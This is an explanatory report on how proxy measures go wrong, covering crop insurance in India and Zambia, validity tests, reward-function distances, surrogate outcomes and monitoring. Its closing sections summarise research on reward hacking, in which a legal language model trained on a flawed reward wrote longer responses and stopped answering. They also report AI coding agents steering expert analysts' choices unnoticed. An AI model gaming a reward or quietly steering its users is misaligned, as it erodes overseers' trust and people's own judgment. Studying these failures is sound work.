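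In 2023 the central government introduced a system that estimates harvests from satellite images, weather data and statistical models. Most states that have adopted it give it 30% or 40% of the weight in their estimates and use crop cutting for the rest. Madhya Pradesh, a large farming state in central India, gave it 100% for soybeans, rice and wheat. Large soybean farmers soon complained that their payouts had fallen, and some demanded a return to crop cutting.

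*Implementation of Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH) in Madhya Pradesh* (Mahaur and Khurana, 2026) is an investigation for the Centre for Science and Environment, a research and advocacy organisation in Delhi. Mahaur and Khurana spoke to officials, insurers and about 50 farmers from 13 villages in three districts where farmers had protested. They concluded that payouts had fallen mainly because people had falsified harvest records in the past.

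The explanation depends on how the programme calculates a claim:

$$\text{claim} = \frac{TY-AY}{TY}\times S,$$

where $AY$ is this year's average yield, $S$ is the sum insured, and $TY$, the threshold yield, is a baseline from past records. Reporting a low yield this year produces a large payout. But the false figure also goes into the records that officials will use to calculate the baseline in later years.

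Suppose an area normally produces 1,000 kilograms of soybeans a hectare, but years of false reports have lowered the insurance baseline to 700. This year's true yield is 650. The real loss is 35%, but the formula gives (700 − 650) / 700, or about 7%. With a sum insured of 42,000 rupees a hectare, each farmer gets 3,000 rupees a hectare instead of 14,700.

The same low baseline did much less damage under the old system. If officials had understated this year's yield by 30% too, they would have recorded 455 kilograms, and the formula would have given (700 − 455) / 700, which is exactly 35%. A constant percentage error cancels out. Madhya Pradesh replaced the source of this year's figure but kept the old baseline, so a more honest measurement could make the payout less accurate. (Under the old system, people could also push payouts above the real loss by understating a particular year more than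 usual.)

### Was the farmers' complaint justified?

Mahaur and Khurana's evidence that the cheating took place is fairly good. Insurers and district officials described it, but insurers gain from lower claims and officials have a system to defend. The similar account from small soybean farmers is more telling. They had seen larger farmers use connections with local officials to get large payouts, while they got little or nothing themselves.

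It is less certain how much of the fall in payouts the old records explain. The threshold is a percentage, such as 90%, of the average of the best five of seven years. One or two false low figures hardly affect it, because the calculation drops the two worst years. To lower it substantially, people must have under-reported in at least three of the seven years.

Another difficulty is that the models were trained on past crop-cutting records and so inherited their errors, as officials in the state's agriculture department pointed out. A model that had fully inherited a 30% understatement of yields would estimate this year's harvest at 455 kilograms, and the payout would be right. The low baseline reduces payouts only if the new estimates are closer to the truth than the old records were. That is plausible, but Mahaur and Khurana didn't measure it. State officials also said that losses had been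 smaller in recent years, which would lower payouts under any system, but farmers disagreed.

The state could test the explanation by estimating past harvests again. One type of model in the programme calculates growth from sunlight, weather and satellite images, and doesn't need past yield records. Running it on images from earlier years would give a baseline that no local official had influenced. It would probably work better for wheat than for soybeans, which grow in the rainy season, when clouds often block the satellites' view.

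The satellite system also has faults. Several farmers described soybean plants that looked healthy but had empty pods, and a local agricultural officer confirmed many such cases. State officials blamed seed varieties and farming methods, which may explain the empty pods but doesn't help a satellite detect the loss. Insurers' technical staff said the estimates could be wrong by 20–30%. In the example, a 20% error in either direction would put this year's yield from 520 to 780 kilograms, and the payout from 10,800 rupees to nothing.

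Field agents are supposed to check the crops at about 131,000 marked points across the state. District officials said agents sometimes treated these checks as a formality to meet their targets. If so, the number of visits is a poor measure of how well the agents have checked the satellite data.

The farmers were probably right that some payouts were too low, and Mahaur and Khurana accept that payouts may not match losses. But if the baseline is the main cause, the farmers blamed the wrong part of the system, and returning to crop cutting would make cheating possible again. Mahaur and Khurana suggest temporarily replacing the historical baseline with an estimate of what the land should produce. That would raise payouts without giving anyone control over this year's figure.

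District officials made the opposite mistake when they said farmers were really protesting because they could no longer manipulate the results. This may be true of some large farmers. But the same baseline applies to everyone in the area, so a small farmer who never influenced a measurement gets a lower payout because of neighbours who did. An agency that dismissed the complaint because of who was making it would leave that farmer without proper cover.

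Other farmers benefited from the change. Several wheat and rice growers were pleased that payments, which used to take years, now arrive on time. In the rice-growing district of Jabalpur, farmers received payouts after several years without any. Comparing total payouts before and after the change would miss these gains and count the end of false claims as a loss to farmers.

### Asking farmers which years were bad

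In 2021 Zambia's agriculture ministry asked farmers across the country to rank their worst years. About 300 of its local officers collected the answers within weeks, according to the World Food Programme's *Technical Report on FISP Index Insurance Product Improvement* (2021). The main published analysis of the rankings, *Farmers’ knowledge improves identification of drought impacts* (Mauerman, Osbahr and colleagues, 2025), used data from 925 villages.

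In each village, 20 to 30 people discussed the worst drought years in small groups, then met to agree on the eight worst between 1983 and 2020. They didn't have to remember how much they had harvested, which people recall badly. Mauerman and colleagues compared the answers with satellite rainfall data, using a method that finds the main patterns in a large dataset. Both sources showed the same three patterns: droughts across most of the country, droughts that divided east from west, and droughts that divided north from south. Across districts, the correlation was 0.70 for the nationwide pattern and about 0.4 for each of the others. The farmers' memories therefore contained real information about the weather, though the match was far from perfect.

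If the farmers' rankings had matched the satellite rainfall data perfectly, they would have added nothing to it. Farmers also know which dry spells ruined a crop. Official harvest figures don't show this reliably, because Zambia's yields rose as the government subsidised more fertiliser, so the same yield could mean a good year in 2000 and a bad one in 2020. Mauerman and colleagues found that the usual method of estimating damage from rainfall and yields would overstate the effect of recent droughts and understate that of older ones.

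IRI and a group of Zambian officials and insurers used the rankings to choose which weeks an index should cover and how much weight to give each period. IRI checked the index partly by its agreement with the farmers' bad years, so good agreement was to be expected. A later comparison is more informative because one of the indices IRI tested used only the farmers' planting and growing seasons, not their bad years. IRI reported in 2023 that simple indices from farmers' input would match farmers' bad years at least as well as other weather products. Aguilar Rocha and colleagues write that indices calibrated to the rankings "outperformed" conventional ones, which is a little stronger than IRI's wording.

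Even with the improved indices, farmers in the average district would have received a substantial payout in fewer than half of their worst years. An index that paid in a random quarter of years would have paid in about a quarter of those worst years, so the improved indices were useful but weak. In money terms, they covered about 30% of the risks that farmers reported.

Farmers' memories can also differ from their measured harvests. Columbia SIPA's slides rank eight years in Karongi, Rwanda, by crop yields, satellite data and farmers' memories. All three put 2019 as the worst year, but farmers put 2020 as the second worst, although it had the best yields of the eight. They may have been remembering closed markets during the pandemic, or have confused one year with another, since IRI says that recollections need careful checking. If the pandemic was the cause, their ranking was a fair account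 of hardship but a bad guide for crop insurance.

Mauerman and colleagues recommend using such reports to adjust an index rather than to set payouts directly. As with hunger surveys, people would have a reason to exaggerate if money depended on their answers. A ranking of years long past is harder to exploit, especially if villagers give it before they know how the insurer will use it.

### Redrawing zones and checking the fields

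Insurers can also reduce basis risk by changing the area they average over. They usually follow district or village borders for convenience. UC Davis' *Innovations in Index Insurance* explains that even an accurate average can then miss serious losses. Suppose a zone covers equal areas of hillside and valley. Yields fall by 60% on the hillside and rise by 10% in the valley, so the average falls by 25%. If the policy pays only when the average falls by more than 30%, the hillside farmers get nothing, though they would get a payout if the hillside and valley were separate zones.

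*Get in the Zone*, a study from December 2025, tested this idea with more than 13,000 crop cuts from small maize farms in Kenya. It used satellite data on rainfall, temperature, vegetation and soil to group places with similar growing conditions, then compared these groups with administrative zones (Virginia Tech, 2026). NASA Harvest's *Where to Draw the Line* reports that the new zones could serve farmers better, though by varying amounts, and that the number and cost of crop cuts mattered a great deal.

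Each zone needs its own measurements, so dividing the same number of crop cuts among smaller zones makes each zone's average less accurate. If yields on individual fields typically differ from the average by 40%, then 20 crop cuts give an average that is typically wrong by about 9%. Dividing the zone in two, with ten cuts in each, raises the error to about 13%. Beyond some point, making zones smaller replaces basis risk from differences between fields with basis risk from measurement error.

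A different remedy is to let people challenge the index. *Fail-safe Index Insurance Without the Cost* proposes a contract for rice farmers in Tanzania that starts with a satellite index. The index explained about 60% of the year-to-year variation in average yields. If farmers believe it has missed a loss, they can request an audit, in which someone cuts and weighs samples of the crop. Malawi's policy had no such clause, so the government had to argue its case for months.

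IRI estimated that adding audits in Zambia whenever the weather index missed a bad year would raise the share of reported risks covered from about 30% to between 50% and 60%. It would also increase total claims by about 25%, because the audits would add missing payouts without removing needless ones. Farmers or the government would have to pay for the increase through higher premiums.

The estimate relies on knowing which years farmers would later call bad, but an insurer has to decide whether to audit before then. IRI therefore tested a rule on the 2021–22 season, using reports from more than 300 agricultural officers. The rule called for an audit wherever the index hadn't paid and officers described conditions as much worse than usual. It would have selected 25 districts, about a fifth of the total. Around half of these had yields low enough for a payout, including places where the index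 had missed flooding, and the rest would have been false alarms.

That error rate is reasonable for deciding where to survey, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary survey, while a missed loss may leave a family without seed for the next season. It would be too high for deciding whom to pay. IRI also warns that crop-cutting results from a full national survey may not be ready until four or five months after harvest. Targeted audits would need to be faster for the money to reach farmers while they still need it.

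### When will the rains begin?

Insurance pays after a loss, but a good forecast can help farmers avoid one. Many Indian farmers sow when the monsoon arrives. If they sow after an early shower and the rain then stops, the seedlings may die. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers by text message.

Forecasters often score such predictions by their average error in days, which has the same weakness as an average loss ratio. Suppose one forecast is wrong by five days every year. Another is right in eight years out of ten but predicts the rain 20 days too early in the other two. Its average error is four days, so it gets the better score. But if seedlings can survive a week without rain, a farmer who follows the second forecast loses two crops in ten years to a late monsoon, while one who follows the first loses none.

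The direction of the error matters too. A farmer who expects rain too early may waste seed, while one who expects it too late loses part of the growing season. An average of absolute errors gives both errors the same weight, though the harm they do depends on the crop, the soil and whether the farmer can afford to sow again. A more useful score would count how often a forecast led farmers to sow before a long dry spell, and how many growing days they lost by waiting.

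## How can a bad proxy be found before a system is used?

People could have caught several of these faulty proxies before they did any harm. Malawi's insurer could have asked farmers which maize they had planted, and the Australian government's own data showed that few benefit recipients had steady earnings. Methods for finding faulty proxies early range from a list of questions to statistical tests on old records. The better methods use evidence besides the proxy itself.

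### Questions to ask about a proxy

A good first step is to write down the concept, the data that will represent it and every assumption that connects the two. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies this practice from the social sciences to computer systems. One of its examples is software that many American school districts use to infer teachers' effectiveness from changes in their students' test scores. A widely used version assumes, among other things, that a student's score depends only on the student's current and previous teachers. Writing that assumption down makes it easy to think of exceptions, such as a student whose progress with a private tutor will raise the teacher's rating.

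Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts, and *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which applies them to search engines, puts several of them as questions. Four are especially useful for checking a proxy:

- *Content validity*: does the proxy cover what people mean by the concept? Test scores leave out whether a teacher makes students want to learn.
- *Convergent validity*: does it agree with other measures of the same thing? A district could compare the ratings with what observers see in the classroom.
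- *Discriminant validity*: what else does it pick up? The ratings might partly follow parents' income.
- *Consequential validity*: what will happen once people act on it? Teachers might neglect subjects that have no test.

Another of the seven, face validity, asks only whether a measure looks plausible. It offers little protection, since predicting hospital costs looked plausible too.

Assumptions about timing are easy to miss. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on the British benefit Universal Credit, which measured a claimant's monthly income over a window that depended on the date of the claim. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and receive a smaller benefit as a result. A tester can find this fault without statistics by running a few ordinary paydays through the rule.

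*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* turns the same ideas into questions for an organisation to discuss and answer on the record, about whether the prediction task is legitimate and the data suit it. Any such list is weakened by the fact that the people answering it often want the system to go ahead. An answer is more useful if it includes what evidence would show it to be wrong. Instead of writing "costs reflect need", which is hard to dispute, they could write "patients with equal predicted costs will be equally ill", which an analyst can check in an afternoon.

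### Ranking the same people by different labels

Analysts usually check a proxy by comparing it with other candidate labels. They rank the same people by each label and look at whose rank changes. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients and 200 places in a programme, and 130 people are among both the 200 with the highest predicted costs and the 200 with the most predicted illness. The choice of label then affects only 140 people, 70 of whom get a place only if the clinic ranks by cost and 70 only if it ranks by illness. The clinic can examine or telephone those 140 instead of assessing all 1,000.

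The comparison also works when the two labels correlate strongly across all patients, because it focuses on the part of the ranking where decisions change. The comparison of three labels in the hospital study did the same.

Agreement between candidate labels is less informative than disagreement, because the labels may share a fault. Bills and diagnoses, for example, both depend on visits to a doctor. At least one label should therefore come from a different kind of source, such as a survey of the patients.

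*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes AEquity, a quicker check for group differences. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct records. Analysts train the autoencoder on increasingly large samples from each group and use how fast its errors fall to estimate how many records it needs to learn that group's patterns. If a label picks out similar patients in both groups, the two estimates should be similar.

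Gulamali and colleagues tried this on the hospital cost problem with a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data. Among patients whom the total-cost label classed as high-risk, the estimates for Black and white patients differed by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). The estimates are on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 39% more records than the other. When they used active chronic conditions as the label, they could not distinguish the difference from zero. The interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16, so one group could still need up to about 12% more records.

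The AEquity check is easy to run and identified the better label, but everyone already knew which label that was. It also assumes that a good label picks out similar people in every group. The check could therefore wrongly flag a perfect label if two groups suffer from different illnesses, and it could miss a label that is equally bad for everyone. AEquity seems most useful for deciding which labels to investigate first.

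### Distances between reward functions

Analysts can make a similar comparison between two reward functions for a system that learns by earning rewards. Each function gives a number to every step the system might take. Comparing the numbers directly can mislead, because functions with different numbers may lead to the same behaviour. For example, two functions might be identical except that one adds 5 for entering a room and subtracts 5 for leaving it. If future rewards count as much as present ones, a robot that goes in and comes out gains nothing from the difference, and the best route to its goal is the same under both functions.

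EPIC, a method that Adam Gleave and colleagues published in 2020, first removes differences of this kind. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two functions over a chosen sample of steps and converts it to a distance,

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Under EPIC, functions that always rise and fall together are at distance 0, and exact opposites are at distance 1. A correlation of 0.8 gives a distance of about 0.32. The result depends on the sample of steps, so two functions can seem close because they differ only in situations the sample leaves out. In 2023 Joar Skalse and colleagues introduced STARC, a family of distances that also removes irrelevant differences, puts both functions on the same scale and then measures the distance between them. They proved that a small STARC distance limits how much true reward a system can lose by optimising the proxy, a stronger guarantee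 than EPIC's.

Both methods need the true reward, or at least a candidate for it, to compare with the proxy. Researchers have the true reward in games and simulations, where they wrote the rules, but nobody has written down a function for a secure livelihood or a fair hearing. Designers can still measure the distance between two reasonable proposals for such a function. A large distance means that the choice between them matters and somebody has to make it, but even proposals that are close together may leave out the same thing.

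### A test that a model can fail

Discriminant validity is the easiest of the four to turn into a statistical test, and the statistician Amanda Coston does so in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. Her test doesn't need the true outcome. It checks whether the model's score predicts one or more permissible outcomes better than an impermissible one. The analyst chooses both kinds. Permissible outcomes are reasonable proxies for what the model should predict, and an impermissible outcome is something it should not predict, such as race.

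Coston's example is a law school that wants to admit applicants who will do well. A model uses their admission test scores and earlier grades to predict whether their first-year grades will be above the median. The permissible outcomes are first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam, which lawyers need to practise. Gender and race are impermissible.

The same score has to predict several different things, so the analyst first calibrates it separately for each one. This means using some of the data to work out how likely each outcome is at each level of the score. The analyst then calculates a loss for every person and outcome, which is larger the less probability the calibrated score gave to what turned out to be true. With a single permissible outcome $Y$ and an impermissible outcome $\tilde Y$, the test starts from the assumption that the model is bad:

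$$H_0:\ E[L_{\tilde Y}] \le E[L_{Y}].$$

The test's null hypothesis is that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permissible one. The model passes if the data make this implausible. When there are several permissible outcomes, the analyst ranks the losses for each person and checks whether the loss tends to be highest for the impermissible outcome. A pass is evidence against one fault only, and a failure is inconclusive because there may have been too little data.

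The admissions model passed the test for gender, which it predicted no better than chance, but failed it for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of the people in the test data. A version that its developers had trained to conceal race also failed.

The race result is hard to interpret because 93% of the people in the data were white. After calibration, even a score made of random numbers would give everyone a 93% chance of being white. Its average loss on race (using the logarithm of the probability) would be about 0.25, compared with 0.69 on an outcome that splits people evenly, such as above-median grades. Calibration corrects scores that are too high or too low, but it doesn't make an uneven split as hard to guess as an even one, so a useless score could fail this test for race just because most people in the data were white.

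Other figures in the paper suggest that the original model does have a problem. If we pick one white and one non-white person at random, the model gives the white person the higher score 89% of the time. The equivalent figures for predicting success are 63% for first-year grades, 65% for final grades and 76% for the bar exam, and none of these percentages depends on how common the outcome is. The result for the version trained to conceal race is harder to interpret. Its score had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, compared with 0.14 to 0.21 for the measures of success, but correlations also shrink when groups are very unequal in size. Analysts could avoid much of this difficulty by comparing how much the score reduces the loss for each outcome, relative to a guess based only on how common that outcome is.

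Coston also applied the test to COMPAS, the criminal risk score from Florida, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome. The score did not pass when the impermissible outcome was being under 25. It also narrowly missed passing when the impermissible outcome was being Black, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. On the same pairwise measure as before, the score distinguished people who were re-arrested from the rest 70% of the time, people under 25 from older people 69% of the time, and Black defendants from others 68% of the time. These results raise the question of how much information the score adds beyond a defendant's age.

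Passing the test would not have shown much here, as Coston acknowledges. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would pass even if the arrests mostly reflected where the police patrol. The test can detect that a model predicts something forbidden, but it doesn't check whether the permissible outcome is a good proxy.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Some proxies are early signs of an outcome that takes years to appear. Medical researchers call them surrogates. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out what a perfect surrogate would have to do. The treatment $Z$ must affect both the surrogate $S$ and the true outcome $T$, the surrogate must predict the true outcome, and

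$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S).$$

The equation means that once we know the surrogate, also knowing whether the person had the treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome. All of the treatment's effect has to show up in the surrogate. The drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats did not meet this condition.

Prentice's condition is clear but hard to check in advance. Checking it requires the true outcome for treated and untreated people, and researchers use a surrogate to avoid waiting for that outcome. A small study may also miss an effect of treatment that the surrogate doesn't capture.

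A more practical approach is to compare many past experiments. For each one, researchers calculate the treatment's effect on the proxy and on the true outcome, then check whether the two effects are correlated across experiments. This trial-level correlation is better evidence than a correlation across people, which misled doctors about the extra heartbeats. Researchers still have to assume that the next treatment will work in roughly the same way as the earlier ones.

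Researchers can also combine several early signs into a surrogate index, a method Susan Athey and colleagues proposed in 2019. The method uses older data to predict the long-term outcome $T$ from the early signs $S$ and people's background $X$, giving $h(S,X)=E[T\mid S,X]$. In a new experiment, the estimated long-term effect is the average of $h$ among treated people minus its average among untreated people. Several signs are more likely than one to capture the treatment's full effect on the long-term outcome, but the estimate is reliable only if they do and if the relationship in the older data holds in the new experiment.

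*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) reports that a 2023 study at Netflix tested the index on 1,098 versions of its service from 200 experiments. Predictions from 14 days of data were consistent with results after 63 days 95% of the time. Decisions to launch a change based on the index were correct 79% of the time. That is useful for a business that can undo a bad decision, though 63 days is not very long term.

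### How a good sign can point the wrong way

A treatment can improve a proxy that is good for everybody and still do harm. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It can happen because the treatment causes harm by another route, as the heart drugs did, or because something else influences both the proxy and the outcome, so that they rise together without one causing the other. It can also happen without either of these, if the treatment moves the proxy in different directions for different people.

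Suppose a school gives 100 students a practice app. The 80 confident students practise 10 minutes more a week and gain a tenth of a mark for each extra minute. The 20 struggling students find the app discouraging, so they practise 20 minutes less a week and lose one mark for each minute they miss.

| | Change in practice | Change in marks |
|---|---|---|
| Confident student | +10 minutes | +1 |
| Struggling student | −20 minutes | −20 |
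| Average of all 100 | +4 minutes | −3.2 |

Practice helps every student and average practice went up, but average marks went down. The school would have seen the problem before the exams if it had looked at the two groups separately and known that practice helps struggling students more.

PROXIMA, Amudala's method for auditing proxies, scores a proxy from 0 to 1 by combining the correlation of effects across experiments, how often the proxy and the long-term outcome move in the same direction, and a "fragility rate". The fragility rate is the share of user groups in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction from the overall long-term outcome.

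Amudala tested it on two public datasets, one with about 14 million online advertising records and one with about 7,000 users of a video platform. Neither came from a series of experiments, so Amudala simulated 50 experiments from the first and 30 from the second. For the best proxies, the fragility rate was 13% in advertising and 68% in video. Decisions based on those proxies still matched decisions based on the long-term outcome in every advertising experiment and in 97% of the video experiments.

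That agreement is weak evidence for PROXIMA, because a company that launched everything without looking at any data would have done equally well. The long-term outcome favoured launching in all 50 advertising experiments and in 29 of the 30 video ones. PROXIMA also picked the same proxies as the ordinary method, which chooses the proxy with the highest correlation.

The fragility rate is itself flawed because it compares each group's proxy with the outcome for everybody. In the school example, the overall outcome is negative, so PROXIMA would flag the confident students, even though their practice and marks both rose. It would not flag the struggling students. Amudala defends the comparison because a company usually makes one decision for all its users. But a fragility rate of 68% doesn't mean that the proxy gave the wrong sign for 68% of the groups, and with so few users in the video data,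 chance could have reversed some of the signs. Comparing the proxy with the long-term outcome inside each group would be more informative but would take more data.

### Predicting what would happen without help

Even a label that measures the right thing can be unreliable if earlier decisions changed the recorded outcomes, a problem called decision dependency. For example, a child protection hotline might want to predict which children it will get another call about within six months if it doesn't investigate. Its records cover 100 calls about each of two kinds of family.

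| | Family type A | Family type B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls investigated | 80 | 10 |
| Another call after an investigation | 10% | 10% |
| Another call without an investigation | 40% | 20% |
| Another call, all records | 16% | 19% |

A model trained on all the records will rate type B as the higher risk. But if nobody investigates, type A families are twice as likely as type B families to be the subject of another call. Type A looks safer in the records because the hotline usually investigated those families, which made another call less likely.

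In symbols, let $Y$ be the recorded outcome, $D$ equal 1 if the hotline investigated and 0 if it didn't, and $Y(0)$ be what would happen without an investigation. The model estimates $E[Y \mid X]$, while the hotline needs $E[Y(0) \mid X]$. Under two conditions it can get this from the cases it didn't investigate:

$$E[Y(0)\mid X] = E[Y \mid X, D=0].$$

One condition is that the records contain some uninvestigated cases of every kind. The other is that, among families who look the same in the records, the hotline's choice of whom to investigate was unrelated to their risk. This second condition is a strong assumption. Allegheny's hotline workers, for example, also consider the caller's allegations, which their tool leaves out. If workers left only the less worrying type A calls uninvestigated, the true risk for type A would be higher than 40%. Training on uninvestigated cases is still much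 better than training on all cases, which would estimate that risk at 16%.

The fix takes about one line of code, but somebody has to realise it is needed, and analysts increasingly leave such work to AI. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for a child protection hotline, a health programme and a job-training scheme. In each setting, earlier decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. Every request described the data and showed ten example rows, but the researchers varied how much else they explained. They repeated each request 30 times and counted how often the code was written to predict what would happen without intervention.

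| Guidance in the request | Models | Child protection | Health | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Six older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Five newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| How the decision affects outcomes and when people will use the predictions | Six older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Same | Five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Exact target, assumption and method | Six older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Same | Five newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

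The results in the bottom rows are unsurprising, since those requests contained the answer. The change between no guidance and a plain description of the setting is more useful. Without guidance, the requests did not state the intended target, so a model that predicted the recorded outcome was roughly following the request. The newer models almost always chose the right target once the request explained what the decision does and when people would use the predictions. Without help, the models did best on the job-training data, which may be because those data are famous among economists who study this problem.

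The newer models' responses often described the problem without fixing it. With no guidance, 57% of their responses about child protection mentioned that earlier decisions had affected the outcomes but included code that ignored this. Most of those responses included a clear warning that the code did not predict what would happen without an investigation, but someone who only ran the code would miss it. Even when Zhang and Coston told the newer models to train only on untreated cases, about four in five correct responses left out all the assumptions the method depends on.

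Zhang and Coston had another language model grade the code instead of running it, though for the newer models the grader's verdicts on the main question agreed with a human check in 104 of 105 cases. The study also covers only decision dependency. In the health setting, the correct answer was the expected cost of care without the programme, so a response could get full marks and still use cost as a stand-in for need.

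### Who chooses the measure?

In principle, an expert working with an AI system can notice a badly chosen outcome and change it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far experts make such choices themselves. They asked 50 practitioners who specialise in measuring cause and effect to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. The task concerned an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative.

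The analysts faced four decisions about the analysis, each with two defensible answers. One decision was whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per dollar of operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). A coin flip, which the analysts didn't know about, decided which answer each analyst's agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that answer.

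They followed the agent's preference 86% of the time across the four decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. Zhang and Coston report a rate of 92% for the outcome measure alone.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake in itself, but the choice can decide whether a programme looks like a success. Suppose advice leads a farm to spend 130 instead of 100 and to harvest 60 tonnes instead of 50. Yield per hectare has risen by 20%, while yield per unit of cost has fallen by about 8%. In the experiment, the coin flips for the four analytical decisions predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent's preference about the recommendation itself had a smaller and statistically uncertain effect, so the agent seems to have influenced the conclusion mainly through the earlier analytical decisions.

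The analysts' explanations would not have revealed this. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. An agency reviewing their reports would have found sensible reasons for a measure chosen by coin toss.

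Turner suggests instructing the agent to make such choices explicit and to explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. That would help, but the agents in the experiment also gave honest arguments, and people still followed them. It is safer for the analyst to write down the outcome measure and the reason for choosing it before using the agent. If two measures seem equally good, the analyst can run the whole analysis with each and report both results.

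## How can divergence be detected and corrected while a system is running?

Tests before launch can't reveal how people will respond once a target is in force. In 2009 New Zealand's government told hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. *New Zealand’s emergency department target*, a study of four hospitals, compared the stays that hospitals reported under the target with patients' total stays, which included time in short-stay units attached to the emergency department. Reported stays got shorter at all four hospitals and were still getting shorter in 2011 and 2012, but total stays stopped falling after 2010. This was mostly because hospitals were sending more patients to short-stay units, where their time no longer counted toward the target.

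The total stay exposed the problem because the government didn't judge hospitals by it, so nobody had a reason to distort it.

### An experience measure with no reward attached

The same design works for measuring people's experience. An organisation surveys a random sample of the people affected, does not use the answers to set anyone's pay, budget or ranking, and plots the results next to the proxy for each group. A help line might phone one caller in 50 a few days after the call and ask whether the problem is solved. Someone outside the department should draw the sample, because agents who choose which callers to survey may choose the happy ones. If the survey team also records how long each person's call lasted, it can look for ranking errors and group differences as well as divergence over time.

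The sample has to be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. To compare two waves of a survey, an analyst needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people in each wave, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares who are satisfied before and after. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed (the significance level). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (the power). For a fall from 70% to 65%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,370 people per wave. A fall from 70% to 60% is easier to detect and needs only about 350.

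The organisation needs a sample of this size from each group it wants to monitor. To show that satisfaction fell by five points in one group but held steady in another, it needs about 2,700 people from each group in each wave, because the comparison combines the random errors of four percentages. An organisation that checks five groups four times a year makes 20 comparisons. It should expect about one false alarm a year even if nothing is wrong, so it is usually sensible to respond to a single alarm by running another survey.

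A large sample doesn't correct for people who don't answer. Suppose 70% of callers are satisfied, and 30% of both satisfied and unsatisfied callers answer a survey. If the response rate for the next survey falls to 24% among unsatisfied callers but stays the same among satisfied ones, measured satisfaction rises from 70% to 74%, although nobody is any happier. The survey team can check for this by trying much harder to reach a small random group of people who didn't answer, and comparing their views with those of the people who did.

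### A legal model that stopped answering

Developers can monitor an AI model more closely than a help line because they can score every response during training. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tried two ways of doing this with a deliberately bad reward. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward rose with the number of citations, legal terms and words in a response, whether or not the answer was right. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

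| On 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Responses with a yes or no in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

The biggest change was that the model wrote more. It was instructed to put the answer at the end, and the program cut off every response at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, which often left no room for an answer. For example, the model correctly answered one question about a contract in two words before training, but afterwards wrote 203 words about the same contract without giving an answer.

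The model may not have become worse at law. It was right more often when it did answer, but this is based on only about 35 answers, and on a smaller set of test questions it got one out of five right. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or simply reached the length limit before it could answer. A test with a higher limit would settle this. They prove that never answering is an optimal strategy under this kind of reward, but an equally long response with an answer would earn just as much, so the proof doesn't explain why the model would leave the answer out. The length limit is the more convincing explanation. The experiment covers one model, one training run and one set of weights in the reward.

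### The rolling correlation and the regret gap

During training, Sahoo and Shenk recorded the proxy reward $P$ and a true reward $T$ for every response. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. One of their monitors is the correlation between the two over a moving window of $W$ recent responses:

$$\rho_t=\operatorname{corr}\big(\{P_s\}_{s=t-W}^{t},\ \{T_s\}_{s=t-W}^{t}\big).$$

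A value near 1 means responses with higher proxy rewards are also better, while a value near 0 means the proxy reward doesn't help identify which responses are correct.

The other monitor, the regret gap, compares how far the two averages have moved since the start:

$$RG_t=\big[\bar P_t-\bar P_0\big]-\alpha\big[\bar T_t-\bar T_0\big],\qquad \alpha=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\bar P,\bar T)}{\operatorname{Var}(\bar T)}.$$

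The bars denote smoothed averages. The factor $\alpha$ converts true reward into units of proxy reward. Developers estimate it from the first tenth of training, assuming that the two rewards move together during that time. If $\alpha$ is 2, and the proxy has risen by 3 while the true reward has risen by 0.5, the regret gap is 2, which is the part of the proxy's rise with no matching improvement in the true reward.

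In the legal experiment, the average proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The correlation between the two also stayed near zero, ending at −0.02. A correlation computed over a window of 128 responses typically varies by about 0.09 by chance, so −0.02 is indistinguishable from no relationship. The regret gap ended at about 1.1.

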